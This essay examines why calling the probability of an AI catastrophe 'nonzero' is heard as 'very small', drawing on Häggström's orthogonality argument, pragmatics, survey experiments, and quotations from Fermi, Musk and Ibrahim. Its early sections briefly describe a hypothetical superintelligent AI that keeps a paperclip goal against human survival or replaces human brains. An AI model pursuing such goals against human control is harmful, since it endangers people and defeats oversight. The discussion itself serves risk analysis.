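# "Nonzero" probability of AI catastrophe: why it is heard as "very small", and how it differs from Pascal's Wager

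## What "nonzero" says and where the misreading was noticed

"Nonzero" means not equal to zero, so probabilities of 0.0001% and 90% are both nonzero. People who discuss the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) often use the word to describe the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Hearers tend to take it to mean "tiny", and some then dismiss the whole concern as a Pascal's Wager, an argument in which an enormous stake makes up for a minute probability. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, noticed the problem in 2021 while defending an argument that concludes only that the probability is nonzero.

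### Häggström's argument

The dispute was about superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. The philosophers Müller and Cannon had set out the standard case for worry in two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together, the premises allow for a superintelligent AI with a goal that is incompatible with human survival. The usual example is an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips.

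Müller and Cannon objected that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics, while in the premise about goals it means only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. They suggested that a machine with general intelligence would work out that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would change its goal.

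Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answered that an AI needs some criterion for deciding whether a new goal is better than its old one, and the only criterion it has at that point is the old goal. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to preserving ecosystems will judge the switch by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its current goal.

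Häggström then found a weak point in his own answer. It fails if three disputed views in moral philosophy are all correct: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent who knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, a superintelligence could be expected to give up making paperclips and do what is right, but humans might still not survive. He recalls a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) on the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as matter can yield. In that case, a perfectly moral machine would have reason to replace human brains, because they produce little pleasure per kilogram.

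Häggström is skeptical of the Tall Order but does not claim to have refuted it, so he gives it a probability strictly between zero and one. That lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. Because he understands a risk as "a nonzero probability that something will go wrong", he concludes that superintelligent AI still poses an existential risk.

The inference seems sound, but it establishes very little. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that "risk" has several meanings in this literature, including the cause of an unwanted event and the event's probability. Under Häggström's definition, a risk exists whenever the probability is above zero, so his conclusion would hold whether the probability were one in a trillion or one in two.

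Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose there is a 30% chance that moral truth restrains the AI, in which case nothing terrible happens, and a 15% chance of catastrophe if moral truth does not restrain it. Then

0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

This probability is nonzero, but it is not small. The doubt about moral realism has lowered it from 15% to 10.5%, and getting it below 1% by this route alone would require more than 93% confidence in the Tall Order. If one also allows, with Bostrom's pleasure scenario in mind, a 5% chance of catastrophe even when moral truth does restrain the AI, the total rises to 12%. If the chance of catastrophe without moral restraint is instead one in a million, the same reasoning gives 0.00007%, which is also nonzero. Doubt about a premise scales down the starting number, but the argument does not supply that number.

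### The footnote

In a footnote to his conclusion, Häggström writes that he is wary of calling the chance of an AI disaster "nonzero" without saying more, since the word "tends to invoke the idea of 'very small'". He stresses that he does not mean this, and that he does not make Pascal's Wager-type arguments. His own probability for an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next 100 years is in the same ballpark as the 10% that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *The Precipice* (2020).

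The figure of roughly one in ten appears only in a footnote, so someone who reads only the main text sees just "nonzero". Häggström does not derive the figure in the paper, but refers readers to his own book, in Swedish, for the reasons behind it.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord described his figures as best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and said that none of them had moved very far. Häggström's estimate seems to have gone up. By August 2025, he judged current risk levels to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages" in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). "Nonzero" would have been equally accurate in both years.

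Writers can argue for existential risk with more specific probabilities than "nonzero." *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks its case into several steps and gives a probability for each, while acknowledging that the probabilities are subjective and the claims imprecise. A reader who disagrees can at least say which step's probability seems too high.

### Three terms

Häggström calls his 10% a subjective Bayesian probability. This kind of probability, also called a credence, is a person's degree of belief. Nobody can get such a figure by counting cases, since humanity has not gone extinct before. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Insiders informally call their best guess p(doom). A credence can still be well or badly supported, like a doctor's 80% confidence in a diagnosis, and it should change when new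 evidence comes in.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction and some other outcomes, but not every disaster. Ord does not count Covid as an existential risk, although he puts its death toll at more than 25 million. A world in which everyone survives but humanity has permanently lost any say in its future could count. The exact boundary is open to argument. Greaves surveys rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. The choice of definition affects probability estimates. A person's credence in extinction can never be higher than their credence in existential catastrophe over the same period, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe.

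Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bicycle is worth 600 euros and has a 5% chance of being stolen this year. The expected loss is 0.05 × 600 + 0.95 × 0 = 30 euros. By this measure theft insurance is a good buy at 20 euros a year and a bad one at 50, although no owner will ever lose exactly 30 euros. The same calculation works for lives. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, considers what it would be worth if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%. With a little over eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. (The 0.1% here is the size of the reduction. Gowers is not saying that the risk itself is that low.)

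### Why "nonzero" is true of almost anything

Careful reasoners avoid credences of exactly 0 or 1 on matters of fact. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". When evidence arrives, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Odds of zero therefore stay at zero, whatever the evidence. Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. A person who gives it a credence of exactly zero would have to stay at zero even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. A person who starts at one in a million, and then sees evidence a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true, ends up at about 50%.

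The rule does not apply to statements that are true or false as a matter of logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4. It may not apply to the Moral Realism Tall Order either, because a claim about the nature of morality may not be an ordinary matter of fact. Häggström admits that he is unsure how to assign probabilities to such a claim, but thinks his crude argument does not need an answer. That seems fair, as the argument requires only that one not be certain the Tall Order is true.

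Even experts with good calculations have a further reason to avoid putting a probability at zero. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) emphasizes that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming its main argument is correct, and arguments sometimes contain errors. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in ten thousand chance of disaster if it is, the possible flaw alone contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Some people have objected that this reasoning might prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil carries no risk.

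The objection is strong against anyone who treats "nonzero" as a reason to act. In his 2025 essay, Häggström himself gives the example of crossing a street, which he says carries a nonzero risk of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He guesses that this risk is greater than 10⁻³⁰, but nobody concludes that he should stay indoors.

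You therefore learn almost nothing about someone's view from hearing that they consider the probability of AI catastrophe nonzero. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers put it at 60–80%, others considered it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought that too little is known for any estimate. The three professors could all agree that the probability is nonzero. So could Fredrik Heintz, a professor of computer science at Linköping University, who calls the risk low but impossible to rule out in Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*. Heintz does think the risk is small, and he conveys that with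 the word "low".

### Two separate mistakes

Someone who hears "nonzero" as "tiny" misunderstands the speaker. They supply a number that the speaker never gave. Linguists call this implicature, an inference from a choice of words to something beyond their literal meaning. Asking the speaker for the number usually corrects the mistake.

It is a mistake to call an argument a Pascal's Wager just because it combines a huge stake with a tiny or unstated probability. Pascal held that one should believe in God because any positive probability of an infinite reward outweighs a finite sacrifice. An argument is Pascalian if its conclusion likewise rests on the size of the stake, however small the probability. Households insure against fires that will probably never happen, but this isn't Pascalian, because the premium makes sense given how often fires actually occur.

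People can make either mistake without the other. Someone who hears "nonzero" as one in a billion and dismisses the risk has misunderstood the speaker but has not accused anybody of Pascalian reasoning. The accusation also does not depend on the word. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of Häggström's 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, charges him with combining extremely small probabilities with enormous outcomes. It rejects his reply that an unknown probability need not be low, on the ground that Pascal also treated the probability of God's existence as unknown. The review misses that Pascal's argument works with any positive probability, while Häggström's depends on how large the probability is. He writes that a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a new AI model ending civilization would hardly be worth raising an eyebrow over.

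People worried about AI also give probabilities much higher than those in Pascal's Wager. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when people working in AI safety were asked about the chance of human extinction within a decade, they said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them said one in a sextillion and then argued that the size of the future made even that chance important. The post's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, and people reason about probabilities of that size without difficulty.

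A commenter on the post replied that critics have a different small probability in mind, the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, whose lives would make even a minute reduction in risk outweigh everything else. That is a reasonable objection to arguments that count those lives, and it still holds even if the chance of extinction is 10%. It applies much less to Häggström's current case, because he has come to regard future generations as "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI. Counting only the eight billion people already alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths.

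## Why hearers take "nonzero" to mean "very small"

The usual explanation of why hearers read "tiny" into "nonzero" goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. He argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect one another to say only what they have grounds to believe, to give as much information as the conversation needs, and to be brief and clear. Hearers rely on these rules, which Grice called maxims, to work out things the speaker never said.

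The textbook example is "some". "John ate some of the pizza" is literally true even if John ate all of it, but most hearers conclude that he didn't finish it, because a speaker who knew he had would have said "all".

### Grice's inference, step by step

Suppose somebody asks a researcher how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the researcher answers that the probability is nonzero. The hearer may then reason like this:

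1. The researcher is trying to answer the question and is telling the truth.
2. "There is a serious chance" or "it is likely" would have been a better answer, because either one narrows down the probability much further.
3. The researcher chose the weakest true statement instead, and so presumably did not think that the stronger ones were warranted.
4. The researcher has studied the subject and has a view on how high the probability is.
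5. The researcher therefore believes that the chance of catastrophe is not serious.

The inference from "nonzero" to "very small" depends heavily on the assumption that the researcher has a view. Without that assumption, the hearer learns only that the researcher was unwilling to say "serious", perhaps for lack of evidence in either direction. Similarly, someone who has seen only an empty plate with crumbs on John's desk can say that he ate some of the pizza without suggesting that any remains. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes work by Goodman and Stuhlmüller in which hearers were less inclined to conclude "not all" when the speaker had less information.

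A speaker can also take back an implicature, but not a literal meaning. "Nonzero, and in fact about one in ten" makes sense, while "nonzero, and in fact zero" is a contradiction. Häggström takes back the suggestion of smallness this way in his footnote.

### The same inference as arithmetic

The Rational Speech Act model turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation. It begins with an imaginary literal hearer, who takes each message at face value and spreads belief evenly over the states in which the message is true. A speaker then chooses among the true messages, favoring those that would lead the literal hearer to put more belief on the actual state. The rationality parameter controls how strongly the speaker favors them. When it is 1, the speaker chooses each message with probability proportional to that belief. Finally, an ordinary hearer uses Bayes' theorem to infer the state from the message.

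In an invented example, the speaker's credence in catastrophe is 0.1%, 10% or 60%, and the hearer considers these three states equally likely. The speaker can say "nonzero", which is true in all three states; "a substantial chance", which is true at 10% and 60%; or "likely", which is true only at 60%. On hearing "nonzero", the literal hearer assigns each state a probability of 1/3. On hearing "a substantial chance", the literal hearer assigns 1/2 to each of the two higher states, and on hearing "likely", assigns 1 to the 60% state.

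A speaker whose credence is 0.1% can truthfully say only "nonzero". At 10%, the speaker can also say "a substantial chance", so with a rationality parameter of 1 the probability of "nonzero" is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4.

At 60% all three messages are available, and the probability of "nonzero" falls to

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 0.18.

The hearer started with equal belief in each state, so the new beliefs are in proportion to 1, 0.4 and 0.18.

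| Speaker's credence | Hearer's belief beforehand | Probability that the speaker says "nonzero" | Hearer's belief after "nonzero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.3% | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 0.40 | 25.3% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 0.18 | 11.5% |

"Nonzero" is equally true in all three states, yet hearing it nearly doubles the hearer's belief in the lowest. The effect grows if the speaker more strongly prefers informative words. With the rationality parameter at 4, the hearer's belief that the probability is 0.1% rises to 85%.

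If the hearer knows that the speaker refuses to give any estimate and would say "nonzero" whatever the state, the probability of hearing "nonzero" is 1 in every row. The hearer then learns nothing from the word, and belief in 0.1% stays at 33%. If the hearer thinks the speaker is equally likely to be a refuser or an ordinary speaker, belief in 0.1% rises only to 44%.

Speakers may also avoid the stronger phrases for fear of sounding alarmist. If we model this by cutting the appeal of "a substantial chance" and "likely" to a quarter of what it was, the hearer's belief in 0.1% rises to 45% instead of 63%.

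The effect of "nonzero" also depends on what the hearer already believes. Someone who has heard that many researchers give figures of 10% or more might start by assigning a probability of 10% to the lowest state, 0.1%, and 45% to each of the other two. After hearing "nonzero", this person assigns 28% to the 0.1% state and about 50% to the 10% state, which is the most probable. The word still lowers the hearer's estimate, but not enough to make "tiny" the best guess.

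A problem with this explanation is that its predictions depend strongly on which alternative messages one assumes. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) makes this point about "if" sentences, but it applies equally here. The example above left out an obvious alternative, "a tiny chance", which is true only at 0.1%. If this message is added, a speaker whose estimate is 0.1% will usually prefer it, and will say "nonzero" only a quarter of the time. The hearer's belief in 0.1% after "nonzero" is then 30%, slightly lower than at the start.

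A hearer who remembers that the speaker could have said "tiny" has no reason to conclude that the speaker meant "tiny". Grice's reasoning leads to "very small" only if the hearer thinks of "likely" as an alternative but not "tiny", or if the speaker has some reason to avoid "tiny". For example, a person who wants others to take a 0.1% risk seriously would rather call it nonzero, since they may stop listening if they hear "tiny".

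The wording may also contribute. Any chance is nonzero, so "nonzero" adds nothing to the literal meaning of "a chance". Hearers who expect speakers to be brief will look for a reason the speaker included the word, and the most likely one is that the speaker wanted to deny that the chance is zero. This leads hearers to compare the chance with zero.

### How people use "nonzero chance"

Dictionary.com's definition of *nonzero* does not include smallness, whereas Merriam-Webster defines *outside chance* as "a small possibility".

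The press quotations in the Dictionary.com entry are more mixed. In Barron's in January 2026, someone remarks that there is "always some nonzero chance that something doesn't go your way", even if the odds are near 100%. Those are presumably the odds of success, so the chance of failure is very small. In Slate in October 2024, a writer with a hereditary cancer saw a nonzero chance of passing it on to any future children. Many hereditary cancers come from a single faulty copy of a gene, which a parent has a 50% chance of passing on to each child, so the writer's chance may have been that high.

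In an example from an earlier version of the entry for *nonzero*, a speaker in Time had reviewed no "specific credible intelligence" but still warned of a nonzero chance. The speaker apparently thought the chance was low and did not want people to relax. In another example from the same entry, a player can stop a game at any moment and walk away with "a nonzero score", and nothing suggests that the score is low.

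On a question-and-answer site about English usage, a contributor to *Does "a non-zero chance" mean 'more than zero'?* takes the phrase to imply "a minuscule chance, a slim chance", citing an Oxford dictionary's example, "an extremely small but non-zero chance". The example supports this reading less than it seems to, because "extremely small" would be redundant if "non-zero" already meant that, and "but" suggests a contrast between them. Another of the contributor's examples, from a work on the economics of European football, is "a significant (i.e. non-zero) chance of winning", which hardly fits "minuscule".

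The answer also quotes a tweet Hillary Clinton sent in August 2016, minutes after releasing her tax returns: "There is a non-zero chance that Donald Trump isn't paying any taxes". She evidently wanted readers to think this quite probable. The joke works only if readers know that people usually use the phrase for remote possibilities, so it is some evidence that the "small" reading is familiar. They must also be able to set that reading aside when the context calls for it.

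A few quotations cannot show how often speakers mean "small", and there seem to be no experiments on "nonzero" or "not zero". Researchers who study words and phrases for likelihood mostly work from lists of common expressions, and the standard lists don't include "nonzero". It is not among the eleven expressions in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which follow a list that Mosteller and Youtz used in 1990, or the nineteen in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022). The closest word studied in detail is "possible", which is related to "impossible" much as "nonzero" is to "zero".

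### Experiments on "possible"

Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 Dutch speakers to put numbers on 29 phrases. Participants read each phrase in an everyday sentence, such as one about whether a hotel is fully booked, and chose a percentage on a slider from 0% to 100%. Most placed "impossible" between 0% and 5%. Answers for "possible" ranged from about 20% to 70%, with a peak around 50%.

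"Possible" literally covers every probability that "impossible" leaves out, so a reading of 2% for "impossible" doesn't imply 98% for "possible". As Willems and colleagues recall, Mosteller and Youtz found that some respondents took "possible" literally and said that it could stand for any percentage, while others associated it with rare events, as in "barely possible". People who misread "nonzero" as "very small" seem to interpret it as the second group interpreted "possible".

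Expertise made little difference. The Dutch sample included 226 people who were statisticians or did statistical analyses at least monthly, and their average readings never differed from everyone else's by more than four percentage points. The sample was not representative, as many participants came through Twitter and a large share were highly educated, so the disagreement might well be greater in the general population.

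On average, though, these participants did not take "possible" to mean "very small", which counts against any simple view that a weak phrase always suggests a low number. The choice of sentences may partly explain this, because hotels are often full and teams often win, and people read the same phrase as a higher number when the event is common. Willems and colleagues give the example of rain in June, which most people would consider more probable if told it is "likely" in Manchester than if told it is "likely" in Barcelona. Human extinction has never happened, so a hearer who goes by past frequency will choose a number near the bottom of the range the phrase allows.

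These surveys are also too coarse to distinguish "small" from "tiny". Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that over half of the percentages people gave in an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants were multiples of ten. Someone who thinks in steps of ten percentage points can't easily report that they take a word to mean one in a million.

Other experiments have looked at how speakers use such words. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed 50 people bar charts of quantities such as how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours". Across the scenarios, about three quarters chose the highest value on the chart, although such values occur in only 5–10% of cases. Yet in a pretest,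 43 Norwegian psychology students who read that a battery would "possibly" last three hours put the probability at 53% on average.

The pull towards extreme values seems to be limited to certain words, including "possible". When 114 British participants in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) chose both the phrase and the outcome, only about 15% of their statements concerned an extreme value. In an earlier climate study described in that paper, people first chose a sea-level rise of 45 cm, which had a frequency of 10%, as an example of what was possible, and later gave it a 50% chance.

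So hearers tend to overestimate the probability of something described as "possible". If "nonzero" had the same effect, Häggström would have had little reason to worry. The two words may well differ, since "possible" is an ordinary word and "nonzero" is a technical one that contains "zero", but nobody has tested this.

### Directionality

Verbal probabilities also differ in which outcome they draw attention to, which psychologists call directionality. "Possible" and "a chance" point towards the event happening, while "unlikely" and "not certain" point towards it not happening. This affects the reasons people give. In an example from Juanchich and colleagues, it is possible that Blacky will win the race because he is in excellent shape, but it is not certain that he will win because he was injured recently.

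"Nonzero" appears to draw attention to the possibility that an event will happen. "There is a nonzero chance of flooding because..." is more naturally completed with heavy rain than with dry weather. Speakers tend to choose such phrases when they compare a probability with a lower one, for instance to correct someone's estimate upwards. "Nonzero" therefore suits a speaker who thinks the audience has ruled out AI catastrophe. A hearer may notice that the speaker is correcting an estimate of zero and wrongly conclude that the true probability must be close to zero.

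Directionality can change what people decide to do even when the probability stays the same. In a 1999 study, Teigen and Brun asked participants whether they would advise a woman with migraines to try a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all said yes when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. Both phrases correspond to a probability of roughly 30–35%. Similarly, "there is a nonzero chance of catastrophe" may come across as a warning and "catastrophe is unlikely" as reassurance, even if both speakers assign catastrophe the same probability.

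### Severity bias

The severity of an outcome has the opposite effect, because people tend to read a phrase as a higher probability when it describes something worse. This is known as the severity bias. Bonnefon and Villejoubert studied it in *Tactful or Doubtful?* with 810 adults in France, who imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness soon. Half of them imagined the two in the reverse order. The two conditions were about equally common, with an incidence of around 4% a year. The final sample included only people who considered deafness the worse news.

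Participants rated how well each of ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor had in mind. The best match averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. They also said whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or tact, and 17% chose tact for insomnia, compared with 60% for deafness. Those who chose tact for deafness put its probability at 74%, compared with 55% for those who chose uncertainty. Among the 295 people who chose uncertainty in both cases, the bias practically disappeared, with averages of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

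The bias therefore seems to come from politeness. Hearers suspect that the doctor is softening bad news, and they correct for it. They may not adjust "nonzero" upwards by much, even though an AI catastrophe would be far worse than deafness. The bad news in the experiment was personal, while a researcher speaking about humanity has less reason to spare anyone's feelings. "Nonzero" is also an odd word for a tactful person to choose. Bonnefon and Villejoubert expected their account to apply to phrases other than "possible", but thought that some would be less suitable for expressing politeness than others.

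Even if the bias applies, the effect of rarity works against it. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read verbal probabilities as lower for rarer events, and as higher for more severe ones once researchers control for how common the events are. Extinction is unprecedented and extremely severe, and the experiments do not show which effect is stronger in that case.

### When "small" is a fair reading

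Many speakers who say "nonzero" do mean "small", and a hearer who knows nothing else about the speaker is right to think it the likelier meaning. People have most reason to say a probability isn't zero when someone might think it is, and that happens mainly with low probabilities. It would be strange to say there is a nonzero chance of rain in Manchester next June, because nobody would think the chance was zero.

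The word "nonzero" is evidence that the speaker's credence is small, but it doesn't establish that it is tiny. In the original version of the example, the hearer ends up 63% confident that the speaker's credence is 0.1%, which leaves 37% for the two higher figures. The average of the three credences, weighted by the hearer's beliefs, falls from about 23% to 9.5%. A hearer who assumes 0.1% is therefore using a figure nearly a hundred times lower than that average.

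Taking "nonzero" to mean "very small" is also less reasonable in philosophical or mathematical arguments. Writers there often state only what they have proved, so "nonzero" may reflect the limits of the proof. The hearer should then stay close to what they already believed, as they should when a speaker refuses to give an estimate.

"Small" covers a wide range. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* lists median readings for nineteen expressions, most of them from a 2015 survey. The median was 2% for "almost no chance", 5% for "highly unlikely" and 10% for "chances are slight". A hearer who took "nonzero" to mean "slight" in this sense would arrive at almost exactly the figure Häggström gave in his footnote.

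## Finding the number a speaker has in mind

A reader rarely has to guess from the word alone, because the speaker's other remarks usually narrow the range. Five questions help, and it saves work to ask them in this order:

1. Did the speaker choose the word, or did a reporter?
2. Has the speaker given a number, in the same statement or elsewhere?
3. Which outcome does the statement cover, and over what period?
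4. What does the speaker assume will happen, or will not happen?
5. Is the speaker giving an estimate or declining to give one?

If a reporter chose the word "nonzero", readers can't use that choice to infer what the speaker thinks. If the speaker gives a number, readers can use it instead of guessing from the word, as they can with the 10% in Häggström's footnote. Two people's numbers are comparable only if they cover the same outcome and period and rest on the same assumptions. The last question matters most when readers can't find a number.

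The period a probability covers can change the figure by a factor of ten. Häggström's 10% covers 100 years. If the risk were the same in every decade, the chance of getting through each one safely would be the tenth root of 0.9, or about 99%, which leaves a risk of about 1% per decade. Few people who worry about AI expect the risk to be that even.

The number a speaker gives can also depend on what she assumes. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, a 25% chance of catastrophe if that happens, and no chance otherwise. If an interviewer asks how dangerous superintelligence is, she may say 25%, assuming it gets built. If the interviewer asks how likely a catastrophe is this century, she should say 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. A newspaper could print either number as her p(doom).

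### Fermi's "remote possibility"

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard learned that a uranium nucleus can split when it absorbs a neutron. He saw that if the fragments gave off more neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might make atomic bombs possible. He wanted physicists to keep any such finding from the Germans. At Columbia University he asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to raise the matter with Enrico Fermi, who had independently thought of the chain reaction.

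Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that Rabi told him Fermi had said "Nuts!" Neither of them knew why, so they went to Fermi's office to ask. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote possibility", and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi objected that this "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

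We know Fermi's words through Szilard's memory. He told the story around 1960, more than twenty years later and after Fermi's death, in a conversation that Szilard's wife recorded. His editors made only the changes needed to turn speech into written English.

Fermi's ten percent was the probability that a chain reaction was possible, but Rabi compared it with the probability of dying. A chain reaction would kill people only if somebody turned it into a weapon and used it. If the chance of that was one in two, Fermi's figure implied a 5% risk of the outcome Rabi feared. Rabi's point would still hold, since most patients would also be alarmed by a 5% risk of death.

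It is also unclear whether the ten percent covered both steps or only the release of neutrons. Suppose Fermi gave the neutrons a 20% chance, and a chain reaction a 50% chance if the neutrons appeared, which makes 10% for both. On March 3, Szilard and Walter Zinn ran an experiment and saw the neutrons within an afternoon. With these numbers, Fermi's probability of a chain reaction should then have risen from 10% to 50%.

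The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that Fermi was really estimating. His essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* argues that nothing in the physics of the time made a chain reaction improbable. He suspects that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter, and would have said "one percent" if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. Yudkowsky admits that this may be unkind to a man famous for his estimates. The essay quotes the exchange from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, where the wording is slightly different.

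Szilard's account gives some support to Fermi's caution. In the months after the neutron experiment, Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson came to believe that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them they were wrong, because the mixture would absorb too many neutrons. The step from neutrons to a working chain reaction was therefore uncertain even to the people best placed to judge it. Fermi's ten percent may have been too low, but it was not an absurd estimate for January 1939.

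Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. "Remote" may have expressed how little Fermi thought anyone should do, as well as how likely he considered the chain reaction. Rabi separated the two by asking Fermi what probability he meant.

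### Musk's "small" and "10% to 20%"

Elon Musk has described the risk in words, in numbers, and in both at once. In an interview that CNBC (2023) broadcast on May 16, 2023, he said there was a strong probability that AI would make life much better and "some chance" that it would destroy humanity. The Hill quotes him as adding, "Hopefully, that chance is small, but it's not zero." Musk hopes that the chance is small, which a person can do while suspecting that it isn't.

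About a week later, at an event held by The Wall Street Journal, Musk was more definite. "It's a small likelihood of annihilating humanity, but it's not zero," he said, according to Fortune (2023) and Business Insider. Reports differ on another remark from the same appearance. Fortune has "a non-zero chance of it going Terminator", a reference to the films in which machines turn on humanity, while NewsBusters' *Musk Issues New Stark Warning on How AI Could Impact Humanity* (2023) prints "a small chance". One of them presumably misheard or tidied up the quotation. The difference matters little here because Musk also called the likelihood small, but an inference from a speaker's exact word depends on accurate transcription.

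At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would most likely be great, but that the chance "that it goes bad" could be "10% to 20%" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). His next sentence was that the chances "aren't zero". Someone who heard only that sentence might have thought he meant a chance of one in a thousand.

In an interview The Economist published on July 23, 2026, its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk that he had given a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, and asked whether he had changed his view. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he answered, "I still think there's risk associated with AI and robots. It's not zero." He added that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again whether he thought the chance was 10 to 20%, he replied that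 in the long run we are all dead, then talked about the heat death of the universe.

She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if he thought it had a 10 to 20% chance of killing him. He said that he would, but that "you can't do anything about it". The question was hypothetical, so his answer does not commit him to the figure. In her question, she also put the risk within ten years, a period he had not mentioned in Riyadh.

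The transcript mislabels some speakers, but the sentence with the figure begins "You said", so it must be the interviewer's. A looser transcript, cnyes' *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋* (2026), also attributes the figure to her. Yet the website that published the first transcript introduced it with a summary saying that Musk "maintained" the chance was 10–20%. The Hong Kong technology columnist Francis Fong also reported the figure as Musk's own assessment in the interview. The Economist's own write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, includes no percentage from him.

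Musk may have raised his estimate between May 2023 and October 2024, or he may only have changed his wording, since many people would call 10% small. In the survey figures above, 10% was also the median reading of "chances are slight".

The outcomes differ too. In 2023 he was talking about the annihilation of humanity, and he mentioned separately that AI might take control to keep people safe, becoming a sort of "uber-nanny". His 2024 phrase "goes bad" could cover both. A person who put annihilation at 5% and the uber-nanny at 10% could have said "a small likelihood" in 2023 and "10% to 20%" in 2024 without changing their mind.

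In 2026 he described a change of attitude but did not say whether his estimate had changed. In September, Axios still listed his p(doom) as around 20%, without saying when he had given that figure. An accurate report would say that he put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20% in October 2024 and sidestepped the question in July 2026.

### Ibrahim's refusal to guess

In August 2026, Fortune asked Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, about the chance of human extinction from AI. "It's not zero," she said. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She attributed this to being an engineer.

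Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, introduces the answer as revealing how likely Ibrahim thinks extinction is, although Ibrahim had declined to say. A reader who trusts that introduction will look for an estimate in "not zero" and will most readily think of "tiny".

The rest of the interview makes it more likely that Ibrahim is really declining to estimate the probability than that she is hiding a small number. She is just as unwilling to endorse optimistic forecasts, such as Musk's claim that money won't matter by 2036, and says that nobody can predict what the future will look like. If she thought the danger was negligible, she could easily have said so. She also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks extinction from AI with nuclear war as a risk to reduce, and she still thinks it would be irresponsible not to talk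 about the risk. This suggests that she considers the probability high enough to deserve attention, though we can't infer a figure from it.

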